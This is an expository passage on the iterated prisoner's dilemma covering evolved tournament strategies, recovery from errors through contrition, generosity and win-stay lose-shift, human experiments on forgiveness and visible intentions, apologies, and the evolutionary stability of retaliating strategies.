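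### Strategies trained to win

In 2017, Harper and colleagues ran computer searches for strategies that would score well against more than 170 known opponents. In most searches, they started with 40 candidates, and in each of 500 generations they kept the 10 best and produced new variants of them. The candidates included lookup tables, small neural networks and machines that switched between a fixed set of states.

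Harper and colleagues ran a tournament of 176 strategies 50,000 times. The trained strategies took the first 11 places, and tit-for-tat never won. Fool Me Once, which is the same strategy as two-strikes grim, was among the best human-designed strategies and came 14th.

The three best strategies never defected first and cooperated fully with other strong players. They retaliated quickly against weaker opponents and could exploit those that tried to defect. Niceness and retaliation both emerged from a search that rewarded only a strategy's own score.

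Most of the trained strategies base their moves on several past rounds, and some use the whole history, so a partner would struggle to work out their rules. This suggests that a strategy does not have to be clear to succeed, at least when its opponents are fixed programs. Clarity may matter more against partners who try to understand the player they are facing.

The trained strategies had practised against many of the opponents they later met, which no entrant in 1979 had done. Their scores may therefore overstate how well they would do against new opponents.

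### Which traits go with success?

The result of a single tournament can mislead because it depends on which strategies enter. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, therefore drew about 11,400 random groups of between 3 and 195 strategies from a pool of 195. They ran four tournaments with each group: one with a fixed number of rounds, one with noise, one with an uncertain length, and one with both noise and an uncertain length.

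No strategy did well in all four kinds of tournament. Glynatsi and colleagues compared each strategy's behaviour with its finishing position to find out which behaviours went with success. In the table, a positive correlation means strategies that cooperated more in the given situation tended to finish lower. The last three columns cover tournaments with at most a 10% chance of an error or of the game ending after each round.

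| When the strategy cooperates | Fixed length | Noise | Uncertain length | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After mutual cooperation | −0.50 | −0.21 | −0.34 | 0.09 |
| After cooperating with a defector | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| After mutual defection | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.62 |
| Overall | −0.32 | 0.30 | −0.06 | 0.60 |

Strategies that kept cooperating with a defector finished lower in all four kinds of tournament. This supports Axelrod's advice to retaliate much better than a win by one program could, but it concerns only the punisher's own success, not whether retaliation made the other players cooperate more or raised their joint score.

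Glynatsi and colleagues advise players to be generous when there is noise, but the correlations in the table suggest that cooperating after a defection goes with worse results in noisy tournaments too. The advice rests partly on the behaviour of the winners, which often cooperated after about half of their opponents' defections. Forgiving some defections may help while forgiving nearly all of them hurts, and a single correlation cannot show both effects.

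Winners also tended to cooperate about as often as the average player in their tournament, except when matches had both noise and an uncertain length. Tit-for-tat comes close to this because it copies its partners. Glynatsi and colleagues suggest that this helps explain its early success, and that tit-for-two-tats does worse because it tolerates too many defections.

Glynatsi and colleagues concluded that a player should be "slightly envious", as the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology put it in a summary of the study, *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies* (2025). Axelrod, by contrast, had advised players not to try to outscore their partners. The researchers measured envy by comparing each strategy with zero-determinant strategies, which are designed to force a fixed relationship between the two players' scores, often one that leaves the partner with less.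 Winning strategies somewhat resembled these, but not closely.

Strategies that try to exploit every partner lose points by missing out on mutual cooperation with the strong ones. Extort-2, a zero-determinant strategy designed to take the larger share, came second on wins in the 2012 tournament but 18th on points. The best trained strategies are more selective about whom they exploit. However, Glynatsi and colleagues did not record who exploited whom, so they rely on the 2017 study for this explanation. Ten of the 15 best strategies in their fixed-length tournaments also came from that study, so "slightly envious" partly describes what the 2017 training produced.

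Grim trigger does much better when the length of the game is uncertain. In tournaments of uncertain length, it typically finished in about the top 7% without noise and about the top 9% with noise, but it was not among the 15 best strategies in fixed-length tournaments. Many of the uncertain games were short, since the chance of ending could be as high as 10% after each round. Restoring cooperation usually means accepting a loss now, and a short game may have too few rounds left to make up for it.

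## How should a punisher treat defections that may be mistakes?

In the re-run of Axelrod's second tournament, tit-for-tat fell from first place to 28th when each move had a 1% chance of being reversed. Such errors come in two forms. In an implementation error, Alice means to cooperate but defects, and both players see her defect. In a perception error, Alice cooperates but Bob sees a defection. Implementation errors are easier to repair because both players agree about what happened.

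### What rare errors do to tit-for-tat and grim trigger

Suppose Alice and Bob both play tit-for-tat, and each has a small probability ε of making the wrong move in any round. Because each copies the other's last move, they are always in one of three patterns: both cooperate, they take turns defecting (the echo), or both defect. Each pattern continues until one of them errs.

- During mutual cooperation, an error starts an echo.
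- During an echo, an error restores mutual cooperation if the player who was about to defect cooperates instead. It starts mutual defection if the player who was about to cooperate defects instead. The two are equally likely.
- During mutual defection, an error starts an echo.

This is a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the present one. The chance that exactly one player errs in a round is about 2ε. Both may err at once, but this is much rarer and does not change the result. Mutual cooperation therefore ends with probability 2ε a round, while an echo turns into mutual cooperation with probability ε. In the long run the pair must leave mutual cooperation as often as it returns, so it spends twice as many rounds in echoes as in mutual cooperation. By the same reasoning, it spends twice as many rounds in echoes as in mutual defection. The pair therefore spends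 1/4 of its rounds in mutual cooperation, 1/2 in echoes and 1/4 in mutual defection.

Each player therefore cooperates in only half of all rounds and averages 2.25 points, no more than tit-for-tat averages against a random player. Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997), in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*, express this average as (R + S + T + P)/4.

The long-run result does not depend on the error rate, so rarer errors only delay the damage. At ε = 1%, the first error comes after about 50 rounds on average, and about 82% of ten-round games contain no error. The result therefore matters mainly to players who expect to meet many times.

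Two grim players do worse, because the first error by either one ends cooperation and both then average about 1 point a round. If they use the memory-one version of the rule, they return to cooperation only when both err in the same round, which happens about once in 10,000 rounds at ε = 1%.

### Four ways to recover from one mistake

Suppose Alice defects by mistake in round 1 and nobody errs again. The table shows what follows when both players use the same rule, listing Alice's move first. The joint loss is how far the pair falls short of the 6 points a round they would earn by cooperating. The last column gives the rule's long-run average payoff against a player who always defects.

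| Rule | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Joint loss | Average against a defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | D/C | C/D | D/C | C/D | 1 every round | 1 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, if Bob retaliates and Alice forgives | D/C | C/D | C/C | C/C | 3 on average | 0.67 |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | D/C | C/D | C/C | C/C | 2 | 1 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | D/C | D/D | C/C | C/C | 5 | 0.5 |
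| Two-round punishment | D/C | D/D | D/D | C/C | 9 | 0.67 |

Generous tit-for-tat here forgives one third of defections, the most it can without inviting exploitation. If Bob forgives Alice in round 2, cooperation resumes at once. If he retaliates, Alice forgives him with the same one-in-three chance, and the players retaliate twice on average before one of them forgives. Neither needs to know who defected first, but they forgive steady defectors just as often, so an unconditional defector exploits the rule in a third of all rounds and averages 2.33 points per round.

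Under win-stay, lose-shift, Alice scores 5 in round 1 and repeats her defection, while Bob scores 0 and switches to defecting. Both then score 1, so both switch to cooperation. But a win-stay, lose-shift player always cooperates after mutual defection, so an unconditional defector can exploit it every other round. Boerlijst and colleagues point out that win-stay, lose-shift also exploits unconditional cooperators. After defecting against one by accident, it scores 5 and keeps defecting.

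Of the strategies in the table, a two-round punishment triggered by either player's defection loses the most payoff when recovering from a mistake. But it can deter deliberate defection, which win-stay, lose-shift never quite does with these payoffs. An unconditional defector exploits the two-round punisher every third round, so the punisher loses as much to such a partner as generous tit-for-tat does.

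Contrite tit-for-tat has the lowest joint loss and gives a steady defector nothing after the first round. Alice accepts Bob's retaliation in round 2 without retaliating in turn, so she has to keep track of who was in the wrong.

All four repairs work well when both players use the same one. If each player errs 1% of the time, the long-run averages are about 2.98 points a round for contrite tit-for-tat, 2.97 for generous tit-for-tat, 2.95 for win-stay, lose-shift and 2.91 for the two-round punishment, compared with 2.25 for ordinary tit-for-tat.

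### Standing, and why a justified defection carries no blame

Boerlijst and colleagues credit contrite tit-for-tat to a 1986 book by Robert Sugden. In this strategy, each player has either a good or a bad standing, and both start with a good one. After each round, a player's new standing depends on that player's move and both players' earlier standings.

| Own standing | Partner's standing | New standing after cooperating | New standing after defecting | What contrite tit-for-tat does |
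|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Good | Bad | Cooperates |
| Good | Bad | Good | Good | Defects |
| Bad | Good | Good | Bad | Cooperates |
| Bad | Bad | Good | Bad | Cooperates |

Alice and Bob both start in good standing, so when Alice defects by mistake in round 1, she falls into bad standing. In round 2 Bob defects, but he keeps his good standing because he is punishing a player in bad standing. Alice cooperates in that round and regains her good standing. From round 3 on, both are in good standing and cooperate.

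If Bob's retaliation put him in bad standing, Alice would be entitled to punish him for it, and the two would go back to retaliating in turn. Over rounds 1 and 2, Alice scores 5 and then 0, and Bob scores 0 and then 5. The retaliation cancels the 5-point lead her mistake gave her and leaves her with 1 point less than the 6 she would have earned by cooperating in both rounds.

Contrition also makes the threat to retaliate credible. With ordinary tit-for-tat, a wronged player often does better to forgive, because retaliation sets off a series of alternating defections. A contrite partner accepts the punishment, so Bob gets 5 points by retaliating instead of 3 by forgiving, and later rounds are the same either way. Alice could defect again in round 2 to avoid scoring 0, but this would gain her only 1 point and postpone the punishment. She does better to accept it at once whenever the continuation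 probability is above 1/3. Deterring the first defection still requires a continuation probability of at least 2/3, as with tit-for-tat.

Contrite tit-for-tat is the clearest example of a blaming strategy, because the player judges who was at fault before punishing. A partner is at fault if they defected without provocation. The strategy therefore excuses retaliation but punishes accidental defections the same as greedy ones. This seems reasonable when players can't see each other's intentions, since any defector could otherwise claim it was an accident.

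A player who remembers only a fixed number of past moves, however large, cannot always work out each player's standing. When two players alternate defections, only the one who started is in the wrong, and the first defection may have happened before the earliest move the player remembers.

Contrition is much less effective at restoring cooperation when the partner isn't contrite too. If a contrite player defects by mistake against tit-for-tat, it accepts the retaliation and both return to cooperation. If the tit-for-tat player makes the mistake, it answers the contrite player's justified retaliation with a new defection, and the retaliation continues. A mistake by a win-stay, lose-shift player starts a repeating three-round cycle in which it exploits the contrite player, then both defect, then the contrite player exploits it. Each side averages 2 points a round. Boerlijst and colleagues calculate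 that the two rules cooperate together only a third of the time in the long run, although each recovers quickly against a copy of itself.

### When the players remember different histories

Perception errors undo contrite tit-for-tat even between two players who both use it. Suppose both cooperate in round 1, but Alice sees Bob defect.

| Round | Alice | Bob | Alice's view afterwards | Bob's view afterwards |
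|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | C | Bob is in bad standing | Both are in good standing |
| 2 | D | C | Both are in good standing | Alice is in bad standing |
| 3 | C | D | Bob is in bad standing | Both are in good standing |
| 4 | D | C | Both are in good standing | Alice is in bad standing |

Alice defects in round 2, thinking she is punishing Bob. Bob sees an unprovoked defection and punishes her in round 3, which she also sees as unprovoked. Both apply the rule correctly and neither becomes contrite, so they keep punishing each other in turn, averaging 2.5 points each per round until another error occurs.

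Generous tit-for-tat recovers from a misread move as easily as from a mistaken one, because one of the players soon forgives a defection. Win-stay, lose-shift also recovers, after one round in which Alice defects while Bob cooperates and another in which both defect.

The two-round punishments get out of step because Bob starts his a round after Alice starts hers. She defects in rounds 2 and 3, and he defects in rounds 3 and 4. Alice is cooperating again by round 4, so she treats his defection in that round as a new offence. The pair settles into a cycle that earns each player 2 points a round.

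Boerlijst and colleagues propose a rule called Prudent Pavlov that avoids this. ("Pavlov" is another name for win-stay, lose-shift.) Prudent Pavlov returns to cooperation only after two rounds of mutual defection. After the misread move, Alice defects three times and Bob twice, and both cooperate again in the same round. A player who always defects can still exploit the rule every third round.

A punisher who expects only implementation errors can do best by keeping track of who was at fault. If the players may perceive the same move differently, it is safer to use a rule that restores cooperation even when they disagree about who was to blame.

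### Do people give a partner the benefit of the doubt?

Fudenberg and colleagues tested how 384 subjects handled implementation errors. After each round, the game continued with probability 7/8. In the main treatments, the computer reversed each intended move with probability 1/8. Subjects knew these probabilities and were told when the computer had reversed their own move, but they saw only the move their partner ended up making, not the move the partner had intended.

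A subject who cooperated gave up 2 points and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8 points, so the ratio of benefit to cost ranged from 1.5 to 4. At a ratio of 1.5, defecting in every round was the only equilibrium. The figures come from the last four repeated games in each session.

| Benefit-to-cost ratio | Error rate | Cooperation in all rounds | Cooperation right after partner's first defection | Return to cooperation after retaliating |
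|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1/8 | 32% | 29% | 15% |
| 2 | 1/8 | 49% | 63% | 18% |
| 2.5 | 1/8 | 61% | 67% | 33% |
| 4 | 1/8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |
| 4 | 1/16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 4 | None | 78% | 42% | 19% |

At a ratio of 4, errors made subjects more willing to overlook a first defection, and many said afterwards that they had assumed it was an accident. But subjects were slightly more lenient when errors were half as common, which surprised Fudenberg and colleagues.

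The mix of partners may explain it. By their estimates, 23% of subjects always defected when the error rate was 1/8, and 5% did when it was 1/16. A first-round defection therefore came from an unconditional defector about two thirds of the time at the higher error rate, but less than a third of the time at the lower one. How much benefit of the doubt a partner deserves depends on how common unconditional defectors are, as well as on how often people make mistakes.

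Fudenberg and colleagues simulated each rule against the mix of strategies they estimated their subjects used. The table gives each rule's expected points per repeated game at an error rate of 1/8.

| Rule | Ratio 1.5 | Ratio 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | −1.25 | 28.13 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.40 | 29.01 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 1.53 | 29.67 |
| Grim trigger | 3.02 | 23.99 |
| Grim trigger after three straight rounds with a defection | 1.79 | 29.23 |
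| Win-stay, lose-shift | 0.72 | 25.36 |
| Always defect | 3.73 | 21.04 |

At a ratio of 4, tit-for-tat (forgiving but not lenient) and the patient version of grim trigger (lenient but not forgiving) score within about 2% of tit-for-two-tats, which is both. Ordinary grim trigger, which is neither, scores 19% less. Having one of the two traits therefore matters much more than adding the second, at least in games that last about eight rounds. At a ratio of 1.5, patience of any kind loses points because so many partners defect on purpose.

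Win-stay, lose-shift is an equilibrium at a ratio of 4, but Fudenberg and colleagues found no evidence that anyone used it at this error rate. Subjects were right to avoid it because so many of their partners always defected.

Errors can also help a lenient rule deter defection. Without errors, a player can defect once against a partner who punishes only after two bad rounds in a row, then return to cooperating and go unpunished. With errors, the player might defect by accident in the next round and set off permanent punishment. At a ratio of 4, this risk is enough to make this version of grim trigger an equilibrium when the error rate is between about 3% and 28%.

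Kindness does not seem to explain the leniency, since subjects who gave more money away in a separate task at the end were no more likely to overlook a first defection. Camerer and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2016 and found a significant result in the same direction as Fudenberg and colleagues had.

### When players can see what the partner intended

If people are lenient because they cannot tell accidents from greed, they should need less leniency once they can. Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2013), in *It's the thought that counts*, kept the same error rate and continuation probability but showed 84 subjects both the partner's intended move and the actual one. They compared these subjects with others who saw only actual moves or whose games had no errors.

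| Benefit-to-cost ratio | Cooperation, intentions hidden | Cooperation, intentions visible | Cooperation, no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 32% | 60% | 49% |
| 4 | 59% | 75% | 78% |

When subjects could see their partners' intended moves, cooperation rose to about the level of games without errors. This fits the theory, because players who respond only to intentions can ignore the errors. When a partner's intended and actual moves differed, 82% of subjects' next moves matched the intended one.

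At a ratio of 4, subjects overlooked 55% of first defections when they could see intentions, compared with 66% when they could not. Seeing intentions also led them to use simpler rules, and the share of cooperative strategies that relied on at most the previous round rose from 43% to 81%. Subjects in the earlier experiment were apparently patient largely because they were trying to work out what their partners had meant.

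A minority of subjects still took results into account. At a ratio of 1.5, about 15% followed a punitive rule that counted an accidental defection against the partner. At a ratio of 4, about 19% followed a tolerant rule that forgave a partner who had tried to defect but cooperated by accident. The evidence for tolerance is weaker, because after an attempted defection, subjects cooperated 36% of the time if the partner had accidentally cooperated and 28% if not, a difference that could easily be chance.

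Rand and colleagues did not assign people at random to the two conditions, because the subjects who could not see intentions all came from the earlier experiment. The lack of random assignment probably does not explain the main result, since they recruited both groups in the same way from the same laboratory and the gap at a ratio of 1.5 is large.

Players can sometimes infer a partner's move without seeing it. Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler (2025) designed a game in which each player's move produces a noisy public signal. The two signals are identical if both players make the same move, and the computer draws them independently if the moves differ. A player who cooperated and sees two different signals therefore knows that the partner defected. If both signals are bad, the partner may still have cooperated, because noise can make both signals bad at once.

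### Working out who deviated from a long record

A punisher can learn little from a single defection about whether a partner is careless or dishonest, but may learn a lot from a long record. *Identifying the Deviator* (Alon, Gunby and colleagues, 2022) studies this problem in a general setting without payoffs. Each player has a prescribed rule, which may involve chance, and the players should together reach some target. If they miss it, a blame function uses the complete record of play to select one player as the deviator.

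A good blame function rarely accuses the innocent. Suppose one player deviates in any way at all while the others follow their rules. Alon and colleagues limit the probability that the group misses the target and the function names somebody else. If n players who all follow their rules would miss the target with probability less than m, some blame function keeps this probability to at most

2√((n − 1)m)

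For two players, the limit is 2% if m is 0.01% and 20% if m is 1%. If players who follow their rules are certain to reach the target, the chance of blaming an innocent player can be zero.

In an easy case, Alice and Bob are each supposed to toss a fair coin every round and report the result. If heads do not make up half of all reports in the long run, an observer can count each player's heads separately to find who deviated. Blame is harder to assign when the failure involves both players.

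In one of Alon and colleagues' examples, Alice acts in odd rounds and Bob in even rounds. In round n, the player whose turn it is should choose 1 with a small probability, say 0.05/n, and otherwise 0. The players miss the target if Bob ever chooses 1 immediately after Alice does. Two honest players would miss it only about 0.17% of the time.

The blame function adds up 1/(n + 1) for every round n in which Alice chose 1. It blames Alice if the total is more than 1, and Bob otherwise. If Alice chose 1 only in round 1 and Bob followed in round 2, her total is 0.5, so the function blames Bob. If she chose 1 in rounds 1, 3, 5 and 7 before Bob followed in round 8, her total is about 1.04, and it blames her.

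If Alice is honest, her expected total is below 0.05, so her total exceeds 1 less than 5% of the time, whatever Bob does. If Bob is honest and Alice's total is 1 or less, the chance that he ever chooses 1 right after her is at most 5%. So neither player can frame the other with probability above 5%.

In a noisy prisoner's dilemma, a punisher could use the same idea to accept ordinary slips but punish a partner who slips suspiciously often, though it would need to know the error rate in advance. The guarantee also assumes that only one player deviates and that the observer sees the entire infinite record, so a player can't use it to decide what to do after the third defection in ten rounds. So far the idea has been used mainly in proofs. *Stochastic Games with General Payoff Functions* (Flesch and Solan, 2022) relies on it to show that every game in a very broad class has some point from which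 the players can come arbitrarily close to an equilibrium.

### Apologies, real and fake

In *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good*, Arechar, Dreber and colleagues (2017) tested whether stating intentions helps players who cannot show them. Subjects played with errors and could tell their partner which move they had intended. Most messages were honest, although most subjects lied at least occasionally. The messages raised cooperation when the returns to cooperating were high and lowered it when those returns were low. Arechar and colleagues conclude that such messages help only when players already have a selfish reason to cooperate.

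An apology may be more convincing if it lowers the apologiser's payoff or is hard to fake. *When It's Good to Feel Bad* (Rosenstock and O'Connor, 2018) models both possibilities in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Its "guilt-prone" player follows grim trigger with two changes: it gives up some payoff to apologise after defecting by accident, and it returns to cooperation when a partner apologises. A "faker" defects in every round and apologises each time. A guilt-prone player's apology always works, while a faker's works with probability p.

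In a game that lasts 20 rounds on average, with a 1% error rate, two guilt-prone players earn about 40 points each. If a faker loses no points by apologizing and its apologies work 95% of the time, it fools a guilt-prone partner for about ten rounds before the partner stops believing it. The faker then earns about 40.5 points, slightly more than it would by being honest. If the apologies work only 90% of the time, it earns about 34.

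A penalty for each apology falls mostly on fakers, because they apologise so often. If the penalty is 0.4 points, a guilt-prone player loses about 0.08 points a game for its rare accidents, while a faker loses about 4 points before its partner realises the apologies are fake. If fake apologies always worked, however, the faker would earn 3 points a round minus the penalty, so the penalty would have to exceed 1 point to make honesty the better choice.

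Rosenstock and O'Connor also ran 10,000 simulated populations for each setting, in which more successful strategies became more common. Guilt-prone players took over most often at an apology cost of 0.4 when fake apologies worked 95% of the time, and at 0.2 when they worked 90% of the time. When fake apologies were easier to spot, any cost made guilt-prone players less likely to succeed, because it hurt honest apologisers and wasn't needed to deter fakers. Making apologies more costly for fakers than for honest players always helped guilt-prone players.

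Guilt-prone players also follow a kind of blaming strategy. They treat an apology as evidence that the defection was an accident, and punish only if they get no apology or don't believe the one they get. This makes them more generous than contrite tit-for-tat, which punishes accidents too. But Rosenstock and O'Connor assume in their model that everyone who apologises sincerely also accepts apologies, and they acknowledge that they do not explain how the two habits came to go together. A player who apologised to partners who never forgave would lose payoff by apologising and get nothing in return.

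## Do retaliating strategies spread in a population, and what undoes them?

In most evolutionary models of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, as in Rosenstock and O'Connor's simulations of apology, more successful strategies become more common. Players meet partners at random and play a repeated game, and the better a strategy scores, the more players copy or inherit it in the next generation. Occasionally a player switches to a random strategy, which modellers call a mutation. Each strategy's score changes as the mix of strategies changes.

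### How many retaliators it takes

Suppose a large population contains only tit-for-tat players and unconditional defectors, and the continuation probability is 0.9. The table gives each player's expected total.

| Player | Against tit-for-tat | Against an unconditional defector |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 9 |
| Unconditional defector | 14 | 10 |

A tit-for-tat player's expected score against a defector is 9 points: 0 in the first round, then 1 point a round for an expected nine more rounds. Tah and Benjamin (2024) add up the payoffs for this pairing in the same way in *Selection pressure/Noise driven cooperative behaviour in the thermodynamic limit of repeated games*.

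If tit-for-tat players make up a share x of the population, they average 30x + 9(1 − x) points and defectors average 14x + 10(1 − x). A tit-for-tat player scores 16 points more than a defector does against a tit-for-tat player, but 1 point less against a defector. Tit-for-tat therefore does better on average when 16x is more than 1 − x, so it spreads if it makes up more than 1/17 of the population, or about 6%, and dies out below that share.

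For other continuation probabilities δ, the threshold is (1 − δ)/(3δ − 1), which is 20% at δ = 0.75 and about 0.5% at δ = 0.99. At δ = 0.5 it reaches 100%, so tit-for-tat cannot spread.

A few retaliators can get past the threshold if they mostly meet each other, or by luck in a small population. Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*, calculate that a single tit-for-tat player in a population of 100 has a 1.3% chance of taking over from unconditional defectors, compared with 1% for a mutant with no advantage or disadvantage. In their model, tit-for-tat averages the same payoff as a defector when the two meet, so it has no first-round loss to make up.

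Retaliators must also arise before they can spread. In *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, reciprocity never appeared on its own, and the evolved populations consisted mostly of plain defectors. When the researchers added about one reciprocator per generation, reciprocators persisted in all 15 simulations.

### How cooperators let defectors back in

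In a population of tit-for-tat players, an unconditional cooperator also scores 30, so its share rises and falls by chance, a process called neutral drift. A defector's expected score is 50 against an unconditional cooperator but only 14 against a tit-for-tat player. If unconditional cooperators make up a share y of the population, the first defectors average 14 + 36y points, which exceeds everyone else's 30 once y is above 4/9, or about 44%.

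At that point defectors start to spread, but they do not necessarily take over. An unconditional cooperator gets 0 from a defector while tit-for-tat gets 9, so the unconditional cooperators die out first, and defectors do badly without them.

The replicator equation, the standard model of an infinitely large population, shows when the outbreak fails. In this model, a strategy's share grows at a rate equal to its lead over the average score. Let s be the number of unconditional cooperators per tit-for-tat player, s₀ its value when the first few defectors arrive, and w the number of defectors per tit-for-tat player. Solving the equation with the payoffs above gives

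w = 16 − 2s − (16 − 2s₀)(s₀/s)^(1/9)

As the outbreak removes cooperators, s falls. The defectors die out if s₀ is below 8, because w eventually returns to 0, but w grows without limit if s₀ is above 8. Defectors therefore take over only if unconditional cooperators made up more than 8/9 of the population (about 89%) when the outbreak began. If unconditional cooperators started at 60%, defectors peak at about a fifth of the population and then disappear, leaving roughly three tit-for-tat players for every unconditional cooperator.

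A full cycle at δ = 0.9 looks like this:

1. Everyone defects and scores 10.
2. Tit-for-tat passes 6% of the population and spreads until everyone scores 30.
3. Unconditional cooperators drift upwards. Everyone still scores 30, so the scores give no warning.
4. When few retaliators are left, a defector arrives and scores close to 50. Its strategy spreads until everyone scores 10 again.

Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005), in *Evolutionary cycles of cooperation and defection*, found this cycle in finite populations with the same three strategies, even though only unconditional defection scored strictly higher against itself than the other two strategies scored against it.

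When more strategies are available, a population can escape defection in other ways. García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, describe one that begins with a version of tit-for-tat that defects in the first round. Among unconditional defectors, this version always defects and earns the same payoff as they do, so it can become more common by chance. A strategy that cooperates in the first two rounds and then copies its partner can establish lasting cooperation with it. At δ = 0.9, this second strategy does better than the defectors once the tit-for-tat variant exceeds about 10% of the population.

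García and van Veelen also ran simulations in which strategies could become arbitrarily complex. Populations of 512 and 1,024 players started with everyone defecting and kept moving between cooperation and defection. They point out that cooperation rose in some earlier simulations, but the runs were too short to show whether it would collapse. A result from a few hundred generations may therefore show cooperation rising but miss its later decline.

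### Errors turn drift into selection

Errors give unconditional cooperators an advantage over tit-for-tat players. In long games with rare errors, two tit-for-tat players average only 2.25 points a round because mistakes set off feuds between them. An unconditional cooperator averages close to 3 with a tit-for-tat partner, because it never retaliates and so each mistake does little damage. Unconditional cooperators therefore no longer need luck to replace tit-for-tat players. Baek and colleagues find that unconditional cooperators invade easily and that defectors then quickly exploit them.

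Tit-for-tat may be at a disadvantage even without errors. *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2015) points out that a tit-for-tat player has to spend energy interpreting its partner's last move, while an unconditional cooperator does not. Generosity and other ways of correcting errors reduce the harm from feuds, but the player still has to spend that energy.

### Why population size and mutation matter

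A steady supply of new strategies can prolong cooperation. In *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, Martin Nowak finds that cooperation usually ends because reciprocators drift into being too lenient. In large populations, mutation keeps strategies varied, which slows this drift. Mutation also shortens periods of defection by producing new retaliators sooner.

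Nowak's populations of 1,000 players, under strong selection, cooperated nearly all the time when 0.5% to 5% of players mutated per generation. At mutation rates below 0.01%, they spent more time defecting than cooperating. Above 5%, random changes overwhelmed selection. In populations of 100, more mutation shortened the cooperative periods.

Iliopoulos, Hintze and Adami (2010), in *Critical dynamics in the evolution of stochastic strategies*, also found that too much mutation leads to defection, as does replacing players too quickly. Their explanation is that cooperation depends on meeting the kinds of partners a strategy has adapted to. But their populations cooperated at low mutation rates, where Nowak's often got stuck in defection. The rates are hard to compare, because Iliopoulos and colleagues mutated each of a strategy's five probabilities separately, and replacing a player also ended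 its games.

In one simulation, memory-one strategies evolved among 1,024 players on a grid, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The typical cooperative strategy cooperated 99% of the time after mutual cooperation, 23% of the time after a partner exploited it, and 32% of the time after it exploited a partner. Because it kept exploiting partners who did not retaliate, unconditional cooperators could not spread by neutral drift.

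### What evolutionary stability requires

A strategy is evolutionarily stable if no rare mutant can spread in a population that uses it. Against every possible mutant, the resident strategy must pass one of two tests:

- It scores more against itself than the mutant does against it.
- The two tie on that comparison, but the resident scores more against the mutant than the mutant does against itself.

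Tit-for-tat fails because of unconditional cooperators. All the scores in both tests are 30, so the two strategies tie twice.

The same problem affects every reactive strategy. Suppose cooperating costs a player c and gives the partner a larger benefit b. A player who cooperates in a share x of rounds receives cooperation from a reactive resident in a share q + rx, where q is the resident's forgiveness and r its degree of reciprocity. The player's average score is therefore

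b(q + rx) − cx = bq + (br − c)x

There are three cases when nobody makes mistakes:

- If r is above c/b, more cooperation always pays. An unconditional cooperator does at least as well as the residents, and if it ties with them once, it ties twice.
- If r is below c/b, less cooperation always pays, so unconditional defectors do better than the residents. The exception is a population that already never cooperates, where a version of tit-for-tat that defects first ties twice.
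- If r equals c/b, every strategy scores the same against the residents. Generous tit-for-tat with the same r then ties twice. If the residents already play it, unconditional cooperators do.

García and van Veelen report more generally that when the continuation probability is high enough, every equilibrium has some neutral mutant that can drift in and let in another strategy that could not have invaded alone. This result holds for strategies of any complexity, so more sophisticated reasoning does not prevent it.

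### Emotional and moody agents

Collenette, Atkinson and colleagues argue in *Stability of Cooperation in Societies of Emotional and Moody Agents* that the agents with anger and gratitude counters are evolutionarily stable under certain conditions. They tested these agents against an "Oracle" that cooperates with other Oracles and defects against everyone else. The agents must start by cooperating, and must play often enough to become angry with each Oracle before anyone reproduces. They then earn 3 points a round from each other, while Oracles earn little more than 1 from them.

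This shows that the agents can resist persistent defectors, but not that they are evolutionarily stable. Collenette and colleagues chose the Oracle because it lowers the agents' scores the most, but the definition of evolutionary stability also covers mutants that tie with the agents or outscore them. An unconditional cooperator scores the same as the agents do, both against the agents and against other unconditional cooperators, and it ties with tit-for-tat in the same way.

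A mutant can exploit two of the nine characters, Trustful and Accepting, even without prior drift. Against a Trustful agent, the mutant can defect three times, cooperate once to regain the agent's gratitude, and repeat. This averages 15/4 = 3.75 points a round, more than the 3 that Trustful agents earn from each other. Against an Accepting agent, repeating two defections and one cooperative move averages 3.33.

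Moody agents have the same emotions plus a mood between 0 and 100, which depends on their payoffs and on how fair they consider them. An agent whose mood is above 90 cooperates with everyone. Collenette and colleagues show that in a mostly cooperative society, moods rise until agents cooperate with everyone, and Oracles can then exploit them. They conclude that moody agents are not evolutionarily stable. Doing well is enough to make these agents too lenient, even without drift.

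### Friendly rivals

If unconditional cooperators are dangerous because they do as well as the punishers, one remedy is a punisher that outscores them. Murase and Baek (2020), in *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, searched for strategies that do this and are also "friendly rivals", meaning that two players using the same strategy return to full cooperation after rare errors and no partner can outscore it in the long run.

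No deterministic memory-one strategy is a friendly rival. A friendly rival must cooperate after mutual cooperation, and it must defect after a partner exploits it and after mutual defection, or an unconditional defector could outscore it. Among deterministic memory-one strategies, only tit-for-tat and grim trigger do this, and errors ruin cooperation between two tit-for-tat players or two grim trigger players. Of the 65,536 deterministic strategies that remember two rounds, eight are friendly rivals, and four of these also outscore unconditional cooperators. With three rounds of memory, there are about 7 trillion friendly rivals, or roughly one strategy in 2.6 million.

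Murase and Baek recommend a three-round strategy called CAPRI, named after its rules:

- Cooperate after mutual cooperation.
- Accept punishment after defecting by mistake.
- Punish a partner's defection once, then return to cooperation if the partner accepts it.
- Recover cooperation if either player cooperates during mutual defection.
- In all other cases, defect.

After defecting by mistake, a player using CAPRI accepts one round of retaliation, and then both players return to cooperation. Contrite tit-for-tat repairs mistakes the same way, but it requires a record of each player's standing, while CAPRI requires only the moves from the last three rounds.

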